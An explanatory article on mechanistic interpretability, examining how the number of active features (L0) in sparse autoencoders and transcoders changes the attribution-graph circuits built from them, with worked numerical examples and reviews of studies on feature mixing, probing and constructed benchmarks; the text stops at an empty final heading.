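# How the sparsity of a learned dictionary affects the circuits found with it

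## What is a learned dictionary, and how does it produce a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal computation. Much of the work on language models uses learned dictionaries, which are large collections of features (some papers call them "latents"). Each feature has a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers and an activation that varies with the input and is usually zero. Researchers rewrite the model's internal state as a combination of the few active features and trace how those features influence one another. They offer the resulting graph, called a circuit, as the explanation of one behaviour, such as completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball".

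Whoever trains the dictionary chooses, directly or indirectly, how many features are active at a time, well before anyone draws a graph of the circuit. The effects of that choice are easier to see after following the steps from a model's activations to a finished circuit.

### The parts of the model

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

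$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention module moves information between token positions. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Each component only adds to the stream, so the vector at any layer equals the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all earlier components. "Activations" are the numbers these components produce on a particular input.

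A single neuron, one coordinate in the middle of an MLP block, is hard to use as a unit of explanation because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of those features have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Take two features, each either 0 or 1, and store both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because $h$ is then 0 and both look absent. If each is on independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, and the share of each feature's variance that the decoder misses is $p/(1-p)$, or about 1% when $p = 0.01$. A purely linear decoder misses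 at least half of the variance however rare the features are. A model can therefore pack features together with little error if they are seldom on at the same time and something nonlinear reads them out. A sparse dictionary also assumes that each feature is rarely on.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, every neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. An interpretable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its features are true features, meaning directions the model itself uses. Researchers know the true features for certain only in test models they build for that purpose.

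### From activations to features

One pair of equations covers all the dictionaries that matter here. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open-source library for finding circuits, write it as

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is the dictionary's input vector, and $\tilde h'$ is its approximation of some target vector $h'$. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is the direction one feature reads from, and the matching column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that feature writes to. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times as long or more, but the function $f$ sets most of its entries to zero. The remaining entries are the feature activations.

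In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the target is the input, $h' = h$. The network encodes an activation as a few active features and approximately reconstructs the activation from them. Training minimises the squared distance between $h'$ and $\tilde h'$, usually with an added penalty on activity in $z$. A common measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target.

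A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, but $h$ is now the input of an MLP block and $h'$ is the block's output. It therefore describes a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. This makes transcoders useful for finding circuits. The influence of a feature before an MLP block on a feature after it normally runs through the block's nonlinear function, so it has no single well-defined size. Transcoder features replace the whole block, so the influence of a feature in one layer on a feature in a later one can be a simple product.

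A per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced the graphs described below, reconstruct the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as a sum over every layer up to that point:

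$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

Every feature thus has one reading direction and a separate writing direction for each layer it reaches. A model with 20 layers needs 20 decoder matrices for per-layer transcoders and 210 for a cross-layer one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. Comparing sparsity levels requires a separate training run for each level.

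### How many features are active

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

Some training methods set L0 directly. TopK computes every feature's pre-activation (its value before $f$) and keeps the $k$ largest for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest $B \times k$ values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ is only an average and a complicated token can have more than $k$ active features. Suppose four features have pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on one token, and 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which leaves three features active on the first token and one on the second. The average L0 is 2 in both cases, but different features would be available to a circuit. Barez and colleagues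 explain that BatchTopK dictionaries switch to a fixed global threshold after training, so that the features active on one token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

Other methods control L0 indirectly, through a penalty. A small change in an activation almost never changes the number of active features, so L0 has a derivative of zero nearly everywhere and is a poor training signal. Older SAEs therefore use ReLU and penalise the sum of the activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0, but it also reduces the activations of features that are clearly present, a distortion known as shrinkage. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets activations at or below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In the example, a common threshold of 2.5 would keep three features on the first token and none on the second, for an L0 of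 1.5.

Ameisen and colleagues combine JumpReLU with a penalty of the form $\lambda \tanh(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert \cdot a_i)$ for each feature $i$, where $a_i$ is its activation and $c$ is another setting. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$, and the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. With any such penalty, the trainer chooses its strength and then measures the resulting L0. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the group had to raise the penalty as the dictionary grew, because L0 would otherwise have risen too. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds after looking at which settings gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. This is a sensible working rule, but it selects for graphs that people can read, which may not describe the model well.

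L0 is separate from width, the total number of features in the dictionary. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer research model has 10 million features across all layers and an L0 of 88, so roughly one feature in 110,000 is active on a given token. Their largest for Haiku has 30 million features and an L0 of 235. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, against about 11.5% for the small model's dictionary, even though it is wider and less sparse, but it imitates a different model. When the group widened the 18-layer model's dictionary, L0 stayed roughly constant and the error fell. For Haiku, width and L0 both changed. When both change, a comparison cannot show which one caused a difference in the features or in the circuits.

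### Building the graph

A dictionary supplies candidate parts for a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues use them to build an attribution graph that explains one output on one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same procedure, with per-layer transcoders, to Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models.

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Each MLP block gives way to the transcoder's approximation of it, while attention stays as it was. On its own this substitute is rough. The best dictionary for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the model on half of a set of test prompts, from which the group had removed those the model found very easy.
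2. **Add the errors back.** At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output on this prompt, and add the difference as a constant vector. Each such vector becomes an error node. It sends influence forward and receives none, and nobody can interpret it.
3. **Freeze the rest.** Hold the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation at the values they took on this prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions.
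4. **Compute the edges.** The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, the activation of the source times a virtual weight. The virtual weight measures how well the direction $s$ writes along lines up with the direction $t$ reads along, summed over all the linear routes between them, whether straight down the residual stream or through frozen attention heads.
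5. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges that carry most of the influence on the output.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what attention moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. Changing the sparsity doesn't fix this. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for Haiku runs from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

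Pruning needs a measure of influence that includes indirect routes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, $A^2$ gives the influence over two-step routes, $A^3$ gives the influence over three-step routes, and the total is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. By default, they keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The size of a published circuit therefore depends on the pruning threshold as well as L0. With the same dictionary, the graph for one acronym prompt has 236 nodes at a threshold of 95% and 55 at the default.

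### One edge in numbers

In a simplified example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the prompt has one token, attention contributes nothing, there are no bias terms and the normalisation denominator is 1. The MLP in layer 1 outputs the vector (2, 3), and two transcoder features are active there. Feature *a* has activation 3 and writes along (0.5, 1), so it contributes (1.5, 3). Feature *b* has activation 1 and writes along (0.4, −0.2), so it contributes (0.4, −0.2). These add up to (1.9, 2.8), and the error node is the remaining (0.1, 0.2) of the true output.

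In layer 2, a feature *t* reads along (2, −0.5). The virtual weight from *a* to *t* is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The same arithmetic gives 0.9 for *b* and 0.1 for the error node. A token embedding of (0.5, 1) adds 0.5. The edges sum to 3.0, which equals the pre-activation of *t*.

If the layer-1 dictionary is made sparser, so that only *a* can be active, and nothing else changes, the shortfall grows to (0.5, 0) and the edge from the error node to 1.0. A real dictionary trained at a lower L0 would probably also have a somewhat different *a*.

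| Input to feature *t* | Two features active | One feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Feature *a* | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature *b* | 0.9 | none |
| Error node | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

### Why matching the output proves little

Step 2 keeps the total the same because the error is defined as the true MLP output minus the reconstruction, so the reconstruction plus the error always equals the true output. This holds whether the L0 is 200 or 20, and it would hold even if no feature in the dictionary ever became active. In that case the error nodes would account for all of the MLPs' computation, and the graph would still match the model's output perfectly on its prompt but would not explain anything about the MLPs.

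Researchers want a circuit to be faithful, which means that it describes the steps the model performs as well as the output it reaches. A circuit that only matches the output can stop matching it when something in the model changes. In the sparser version of the example, a third of the input to *t* comes from the error node, which is a constant vector. If a researcher altered the token embedding, the real MLP's output would change but the error node would not. Ameisen and colleagues compare their error-corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

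They also measured the drift by making the same disturbance in the model and in its error-corrected substitute, with attention patterns frozen in both, and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a more favourable test, they took pairs of features on 20 prompts and compared the influence that the graph assigns to the first feature on the second with the effect of switching the first off. The rank correlation was 0.72. The graphs therefore carry real information about the model's mechanism, but they are more reliable over short distances than long ones, which the perfect match on the original prompt does not show.

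Others make the same distinction in different terms. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often count a circuit as faithful if it is both necessary (removing it damages the behaviour) and sufficient (running it alone reproduces the behaviour). Shi and colleagues rank claims about features and put "functional substitution", where a replacement preserves the model's behaviour, below "mechanistic faithfulness", where the account predicts the results of changes that were not used to fit it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) separates how well a transcoder rebuilds MLP outputs from how well the whole replacement model stands in for the original, and requires that a disturbance have the same effect in both models. Mechanistic faithfulness and this last requirement are more useful for comparing sparsity levels, because including error nodes does not automatically satisfy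 them.

Circuits depend on error nodes much more for some prompts than for others. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports a similar effect after editing a single fact in a language model and continuing to use the old cross-layer transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score, which counts only influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error node, fell by a median of about 0.3. A more lenient completeness score fell by about 0.06. The paper interprets this gap as error nodes absorbing what the dictionary could no longer model.

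### Where two circuits can differ

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can both give graphs that match its output on a prompt but show different steps leading to that output. The most obvious difference is in the nodes, since only active features appear in the graph by default and a stricter limit on activity can turn a named feature into part of an unnamed error, as happened to *b* above. The edges can also differ, even between features that look the same in both dictionaries, because an edge depends on the source feature's activation and on the exact directions in which the source writes and the target reads.

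The number of steps in a path also depends partly on the dictionary. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder combined them into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read but may also hide steps that the model takes. This comparison varied the type of dictionary, so it isn't direct evidence about the effect of L0.

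The general account that a researcher draws from a graph can stay the same even when the nodes differ considerably. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the graph contains three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three push towards the same later features, so the researchers merged them by hand into one "supernode". A dictionary with a single "digital" feature would give a different list of nodes but the same general account, in which the model collects the first letters of three words. If the dictionary had no "digital" features and error nodes carried that information instead, the graph would still end in "DAG" but would not show where the D came from.

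## Is there a right number of active features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a dictionary with the wrong L0 learns different features, which don't match the ones the model uses. If so, a stricter limit on active features does more than move activity into error nodes. Much of the literature on sparse autoencoders treats the choice of L0 only as a matter of how much error a researcher will accept for a shorter graph, which would leave out this change in the features. The paper's evidence is strong for small models that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built themselves and suggestive for language models.

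### Error against sparsity

Written as a formula, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

Here $x$ is the vector the dictionary should reproduce, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\bar x$ is the average of $x$ over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means one no better than always guessing the average. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. A sparsity-reconstruction curve plots one of these measures against L0 for a series of dictionaries.

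Error falls as L0 rises. A dictionary that can use up to 20 features on a token can always use only the best 10, so its lowest possible error is no higher than with a limit of 10. The first few features usually cover the largest parts of an activation and later ones add less, so the curve flattens.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, drew an influential set of these curves at OpenAI. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 and, for GPT-4, fitted the FVU (which they call normalised error) as a function of the width $n$ and the number of active features $k$:

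$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

For a dictionary of 131,072 features, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.42 at $k = 32$, 0.34 at $k = 128$ and 0.27 at $k = 512$. A narrower dictionary of 16,384 features would have a higher FVU at $k = 32$, about 0.51. The fit holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

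Newer curves have a similar shape but very different heights. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that describe places on Earth. With 16 active features, the SAEs leave 2.7% of the variance unexplained for AlphaEarth and 8.4% for Tessera, and increasing the width from 512 to 2,048 changes the result by less than one percentage point. For a language model trained on chemistry, *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports diminishing returns as $k$ goes from 40 to 80 to 160. The FVU is 0.42 at an L0 of 32 in GPT-4 but 0.027 at an L0 of 16 in AlphaEarth, so an L0 means little without the model and layer.

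Reconstruction error also varies very little between repeated training runs. Over the eight runs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), FVU stayed between 0.1128 and 0.1131 at one layer and between 0.1543 and 0.1559 at the next. The features can vary far more. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that training the same SAE with different random seeds produces sets of features that overlap by only about 30%.

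The curves of accuracy against L0 slope gently, with no obvious correct value of L0, and each point looks like a reasonable trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Researchers therefore tend to fix L0 and prefer the training method with the lowest error at that value. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, compares a new method with standard training on explained variance at matched L0, across two language models, three widths and four sparsity levels.

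Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could give every possible activation its own feature, which would reconstruct everything perfectly but explain nothing. When they tested whether single features matched familiar properties such as sentiment or language, the scores for GPT-2 small rose with $k$ and then fell.

### How the true features can lose

A small example shows how a dictionary can lower its error by getting the features wrong. Suppose a model has two true features, "French" and "poetry", which point in perpendicular directions and have an activation of 1 whenever they are on. Only French is on for 20% of inputs, only poetry for 20%, both for 20%, and neither for 40%. The dictionary has two learned features and uses per-token TopK with $k = 1$, so it can activate only one of them on any input. Each learned feature uses a single direction for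 both reading and writing, and there are no biases.

If the learned features match the true ones, the dictionary makes no error when only one feature is on. When both are on, it reproduces one and misses the other, which gives a squared error of 1. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.2 × 1 = 0.200.

Now turn the learned French feature by an angle $t$ towards poetry. On inputs that are only French, the match is no longer exact and the squared error is $\sin^2 t$. On inputs with both features, the turned direction lies closer to their sum and the error drops to $1 - \sin 2t$. Inputs with poetry alone still have no error. The average is

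$$E(t) = 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2t) + 0.2\,\sin^2 t.$$

| Turn towards poetry | Error on French alone | Error on both | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 10° | 0.030 | 0.658 | 0.138 |
| 32° | 0.281 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 45° | 0.500 | 0 | 0.100 |

The minimum is near 32 degrees, where the FVU has fallen from about 42% to 16%, but the learned French feature is now a blend. The first small turn always reduces the error, because it removes about $0.4t$ on inputs with both features (with $t$ in radians) and adds only about $0.2t^2$ on inputs with only the French feature.

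The result in this simplified case depends on the two features sometimes being on together (co-firing), but they need not be correlated. If each were on independently for 40% of inputs, both would be on for 16%, and a turn of about 27 degrees would still halve the error from 0.160 to 0.080.

The average number of active features is also a poor guide here. The true average is 0.8 per input, but a per-token TopK limit of one is still too low for inputs with two features, because TopK can't transfer unused capacity from inputs with none. BatchTopK with an average of 0.8 could keep both features where both are on and none where neither is on, so the true dictionary would have no error.

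The blend would change the edges of a circuit. On an input that is only French, the learned feature at 32 degrees has an activation of 0.85 and writes 0.53 of each unit along the poetry direction. A later feature that reads only the poetry direction would get an edge of about 0.45 from it. The error node would contribute −0.45, so the total would still correctly be zero, as in the graphs described earlier. A reader who looked only at the named features would see French text activating a poetry feature, which doesn't happen in the model.

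### Models with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for this effect by training SAEs on data from constructed models whose true features and true L0 they knew. They mostly used BatchTopK, which avoids the example's problem with uneven inputs.

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is on for 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers started an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the correct solution, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any failure, but training moved it away. The learned versions of the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature and no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of the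 first feature was negative.

A 10% shortfall in L0 was enough to cause this feature mixing. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell further. Below an L0 of 1.7, the learned features barely resembled the true ones. Negative mixing may be more troublesome in a language model, because most concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry could contain a negative component for Harry Potter, a combination that would make no sense as a concept.

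A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between features and a true L0 of 11. SAEs were trained on it at three L0 levels.

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every learned feature contains parts of others, and the frequent ones suffer most |
| 11 | The SAE recovers the true features |
| 18 | Many learned features are correct, but others are mixtures |

They then compared the SAE at an L0 of 5 with a dictionary that contained exactly the true features, also limited to five at a time. Over 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. At every L0 they plotted below 11, the true dictionary had the higher error. This is a serious problem for the standard comparison, because a training method that recovered the model's real features would score worse than the trained SAE at those L0s.

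Setting L0 too low early in training can also cause errors that remain after it is raised. In another test, the researchers started training at an L0 of 2, raised it steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps and kept it there for 5,000 more. Many features were still wrong at the end. When they started at 20 and came down to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. The researchers suspect that a low starting L0 leaves the SAE in a local minimum, a solution that any small change makes worse. The SAE might still recover with longer training, but when the right L0 is unknown, it seems better to start high and lower it.

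Setting L0 too high may not always be a milder mistake than setting it too low. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the most common feature into all the others. At 6 its features were slightly damaged, and at 8 most were completely broken. An L0 of 8 is 1.6 times the true value, about the same ratio as 18 to 11 in the 50-feature model, where many features survived. The post also describes a partial remedy, training on two reconstruction errors at once, one at an L0 of 4 and one at 8. With 20 times as much weight on the second, the SAE recovered the true features.

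### What the theorems cover

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, under stated assumptions, that low L0 rewards mixing. Their first theorem covers two perpendicular features and a dictionary that can activate one of them. The second extends the argument to any number of perpendicular features, assuming per-token TopK, one learned feature for each true feature, the same directions for reading and writing, and no biases.

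Suppose that on some inputs features $i$ and $j$ are both on, but only $i$ is among the $k$ largest. Call this event $A$, and write $m_i$ and $m_j$ for the activations of the two features. If learned feature $i$ turns by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards $j$, the expected error changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dE}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,].$$

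Both activations are positive, so the error falls. The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training will move away from it. In the French and poetry example, the rate is −2 × 0.2 × 1 = −0.4, which matches the saving of $0.4t$ above.

The condition concerns inputs with more than $k$ active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the result as applying when L0 is below the true average, but under per-token TopK such inputs exist even when $k$ equals the average, if the number of active features varies. They expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK too. The incentive to mix features probably carries over, but the best $k$ for TopK may be well above the true average L0.

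The theorem also doesn't explain the negative mixing in the experiments. According to a remark after the proof, anti-correlated features should mix negatively, but the formula doesn't support this, because the product $m_i m_j$ is positive whenever both features are on. If French and poetry were each on alone for 30% of inputs and together for 10%, they would be anti-correlated, but the best turn would still be about 17 degrees *towards* poetry. Yet the trained SAEs mixed anti-correlated features negatively, and they didn't mix features at all when the correlation was zero.

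Biases are a plausible reason for the difference. The trained SAEs have a bias vector, which can supply the average amount of a feature that the dictionary leaves out. Mixing the missing feature into learned feature $i$ can then improve the reconstruction only if the missing feature is more or less common than usual when $i$ is on. The mixing would have the same sign as the correlation between the two features, and would be zero if they were uncorrelated. On this reading, a tight limit rewards wrong features in both the theorem and the experiments, but through somewhat different mechanisms.

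### Looking for the right level without knowing the features

Nobody has a list of true features for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that doesn't depend on one. They used the average similarity between the directions that features write along. For a dictionary of $h$ features with writing directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, their decoder similarity is

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

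If many learned features also contain some of the same true feature, they all point partly in its direction. Two learned features that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared true feature, but are otherwise perpendicular, have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the French and poetry example, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.53.

In the 50-feature model, decoder similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the right L0 when the 50 features were represented in only 40 dimensions, which made their true directions overlap. For SAEs with only 25 features, it was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common true features. A narrower dictionary should therefore have a lower L0. Narrowness also causes some mixing of features, even at the best L0.

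The supporting theorem compares a dictionary of perpendicular features with one that mixes a shared feature into at least two of them. In a language model, the true features for related concepts may point in similar directions, and a dictionary that captured them correctly would then have some similarity between its features too. A sharp rise in similarity as L0 falls is therefore better evidence of mixing than any particular similarity value.

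### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

The language-model experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, two small open models. The researchers trained three SAEs at each L0 with different random seeds, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. They compared decoder similarity with sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a known property of a text, such as its language, from only a few of the dictionary's features. The probing benchmark has more than 100 tasks.

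Decoder similarity rose sharply at low L0 in both Llama and Gemma. The bend, or "elbow", where the rise began was near an L0 of 200, and probing performance also peaked there. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, as in the constructed models, but Gemma's had a long, shallow stretch above the elbow, and its lowest point was somewhere in that stretch.

A further sweep used layer 12 of Gemma and 1 billion training tokens. The minimum was around 200 active features for BatchTopK and seemed to be closer to 250 or 300 for JumpReLU. Probing again worked best near the elbow.

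Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then found that most public SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, had an L0 below 100, and concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from a few layers of two small models. The public dictionaries cover other models and widths, and the researchers' own results imply that a narrower dictionary should have a lower L0. The conclusion is better supported for SAEs on the same layers of Gemma with a similar width.

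The shallow curves are another reason for caution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their measure is better at ruling out clearly wrong levels, especially low ones, than at finding an exact optimum. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to reduce decoder similarity. This worked very well in constructed models but needed a lot of tuning in real ones, partly because the curves are so flat near the right level. The figure of "about 200" is therefore more a rough lower limit for these SAEs than a target.

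### Is probing a good guide?

The case for an L0 near 200 relies on probing, and Chanin has since tested how well probing scores reflect a dictionary's quality. The test uses a large constructed model from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), designed to be more realistic than the earlier ones. The model has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Some features are correlated, and some are special cases of others, just as every golden retriever is a dog. The true L0 is 34.

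Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this model, each with 4,096 features, using five training methods at seven numbers of active features from 15 to 45. The SAEs were scored on how closely their learned directions matched the true ones and how accurately each learned feature detected its true counterpart. On probing tasks about a single true feature, when the classifier could use four learned features, probing performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the match in direction and 0.46 with detection accuracy. When the classifier could use 16, the correlation with detection accuracy was −0.22.

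Probing is therefore a fair guide to whether features have the right directions, but a weak guide to whether they are active at the right times. An attribution graph depends on both, and the best L0 for one can differ from the best L0 for the other. With most training methods, activation accuracy declined once L0 passed a clear optimum, while the match in direction stayed high.

Probing also becomes too easy with 16 learned features. Accuracy on the single-feature tasks was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the match in direction ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probing curve that levels off near the top could therefore hide differences between sparsity levels.

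Chanin found a more basic problem by shuffling the writing directions of a real SAE for Gemma, so that each feature wrote along some other feature's direction. The SAE's score on the benchmark with more than 100 tasks stayed at 0.881, because probing uses only the features' activations and can't detect a wrong writing direction. Shuffling would also leave decoder similarity unchanged, since it is averaged over all pairs. Training would never produce such a dictionary, because its reconstruction would be terrible. But the result shows that neither of the two measures behind the figure of 200 tests whether a feature writes the right thing when it is active, and every edge in a circuit relies on that.

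Weak dictionaries can also score well. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely change from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations, which Chanin says include sparse probing. In Chanin's own test, a completely random dictionary scored 0.745, while the trained SAE, with a similar L0, scored 0.881. So training clearly contributes to the probing score, but a good score doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the true features.

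Gao and colleagues' results give the probing peak some independent support. Using a different method and different tasks, they also found that scores for GPT-2 small rose and then fell as $k$ increased. Performance was worse at $k = 512$, where many features were active on a large share of tokens. That level is extreme for a model with 768 dimensions. Their other measures gave mixed results as L0 rose: features became harder to describe with simple patterns of words, but the effect of removing a feature was concentrated on fewer of the model's possible outputs.

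### Tests on the larger constructed model

*SynthSAEBench* also gives a more demanding test of the original claim, although it comes from the same two researchers. They trained SAEs with five methods at L0 levels from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, learned features missed fewer activations of their true counterparts, but were also active more often when those counterparts were off. An L0 of about 25 worked well for most methods.

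That is below the true value of 34, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the SAEs had only 4,096 features for a model with 16,384 and so could not represent everything that was active. The 25-feature SAEs likewise did best below the true L0 of the whole model.

No L0 level gave a correct dictionary this time. The best method's activations reached an F1 score of about 0.88 (1 would be perfect), while simple classifiers trained on the right answers reached 0.974. The clean recovery at an L0 of 11 in the 50-feature model was therefore partly due to that model being easy. When features overlap, some are special cases of others, and the dictionary has too few learned features, choosing L0 well helps but other faults remain.

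Reconstruction error was again a poor guide to feature quality. Matching Pursuit, which selects features one after another, had the lowest error of the five methods but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the activation using only the first part of the dictionary, had the best features despite poor reconstruction.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a separate study, uses the same constructed model with $k$ set to 20 and 100, and its results are less clear-cut. The table shows the average similarity between true features and their closest learned ones.

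| Method | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

All four methods did better at an L0 of 100, about three times the true value of 34, than at 20. With only two levels tested, we can't tell where performance peaks, and all four might have done better still at 34. The measure also covers only directions, which Chanin found to hold up well at high L0. The results fit the claim that too few active features do more harm than too many, but not a simple rule that a dictionary gets worse in proportion to its distance from the true L0. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK at the same $k$ suggests that the training method can matter as much as the sparsity level.

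A learned feature can point in the right direction and still have no causal effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which also uses constructed data, up to 77% of the apparently recovered features in a poor SAE were causally inert, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Some inert features had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with a true feature.

### One level for every feature

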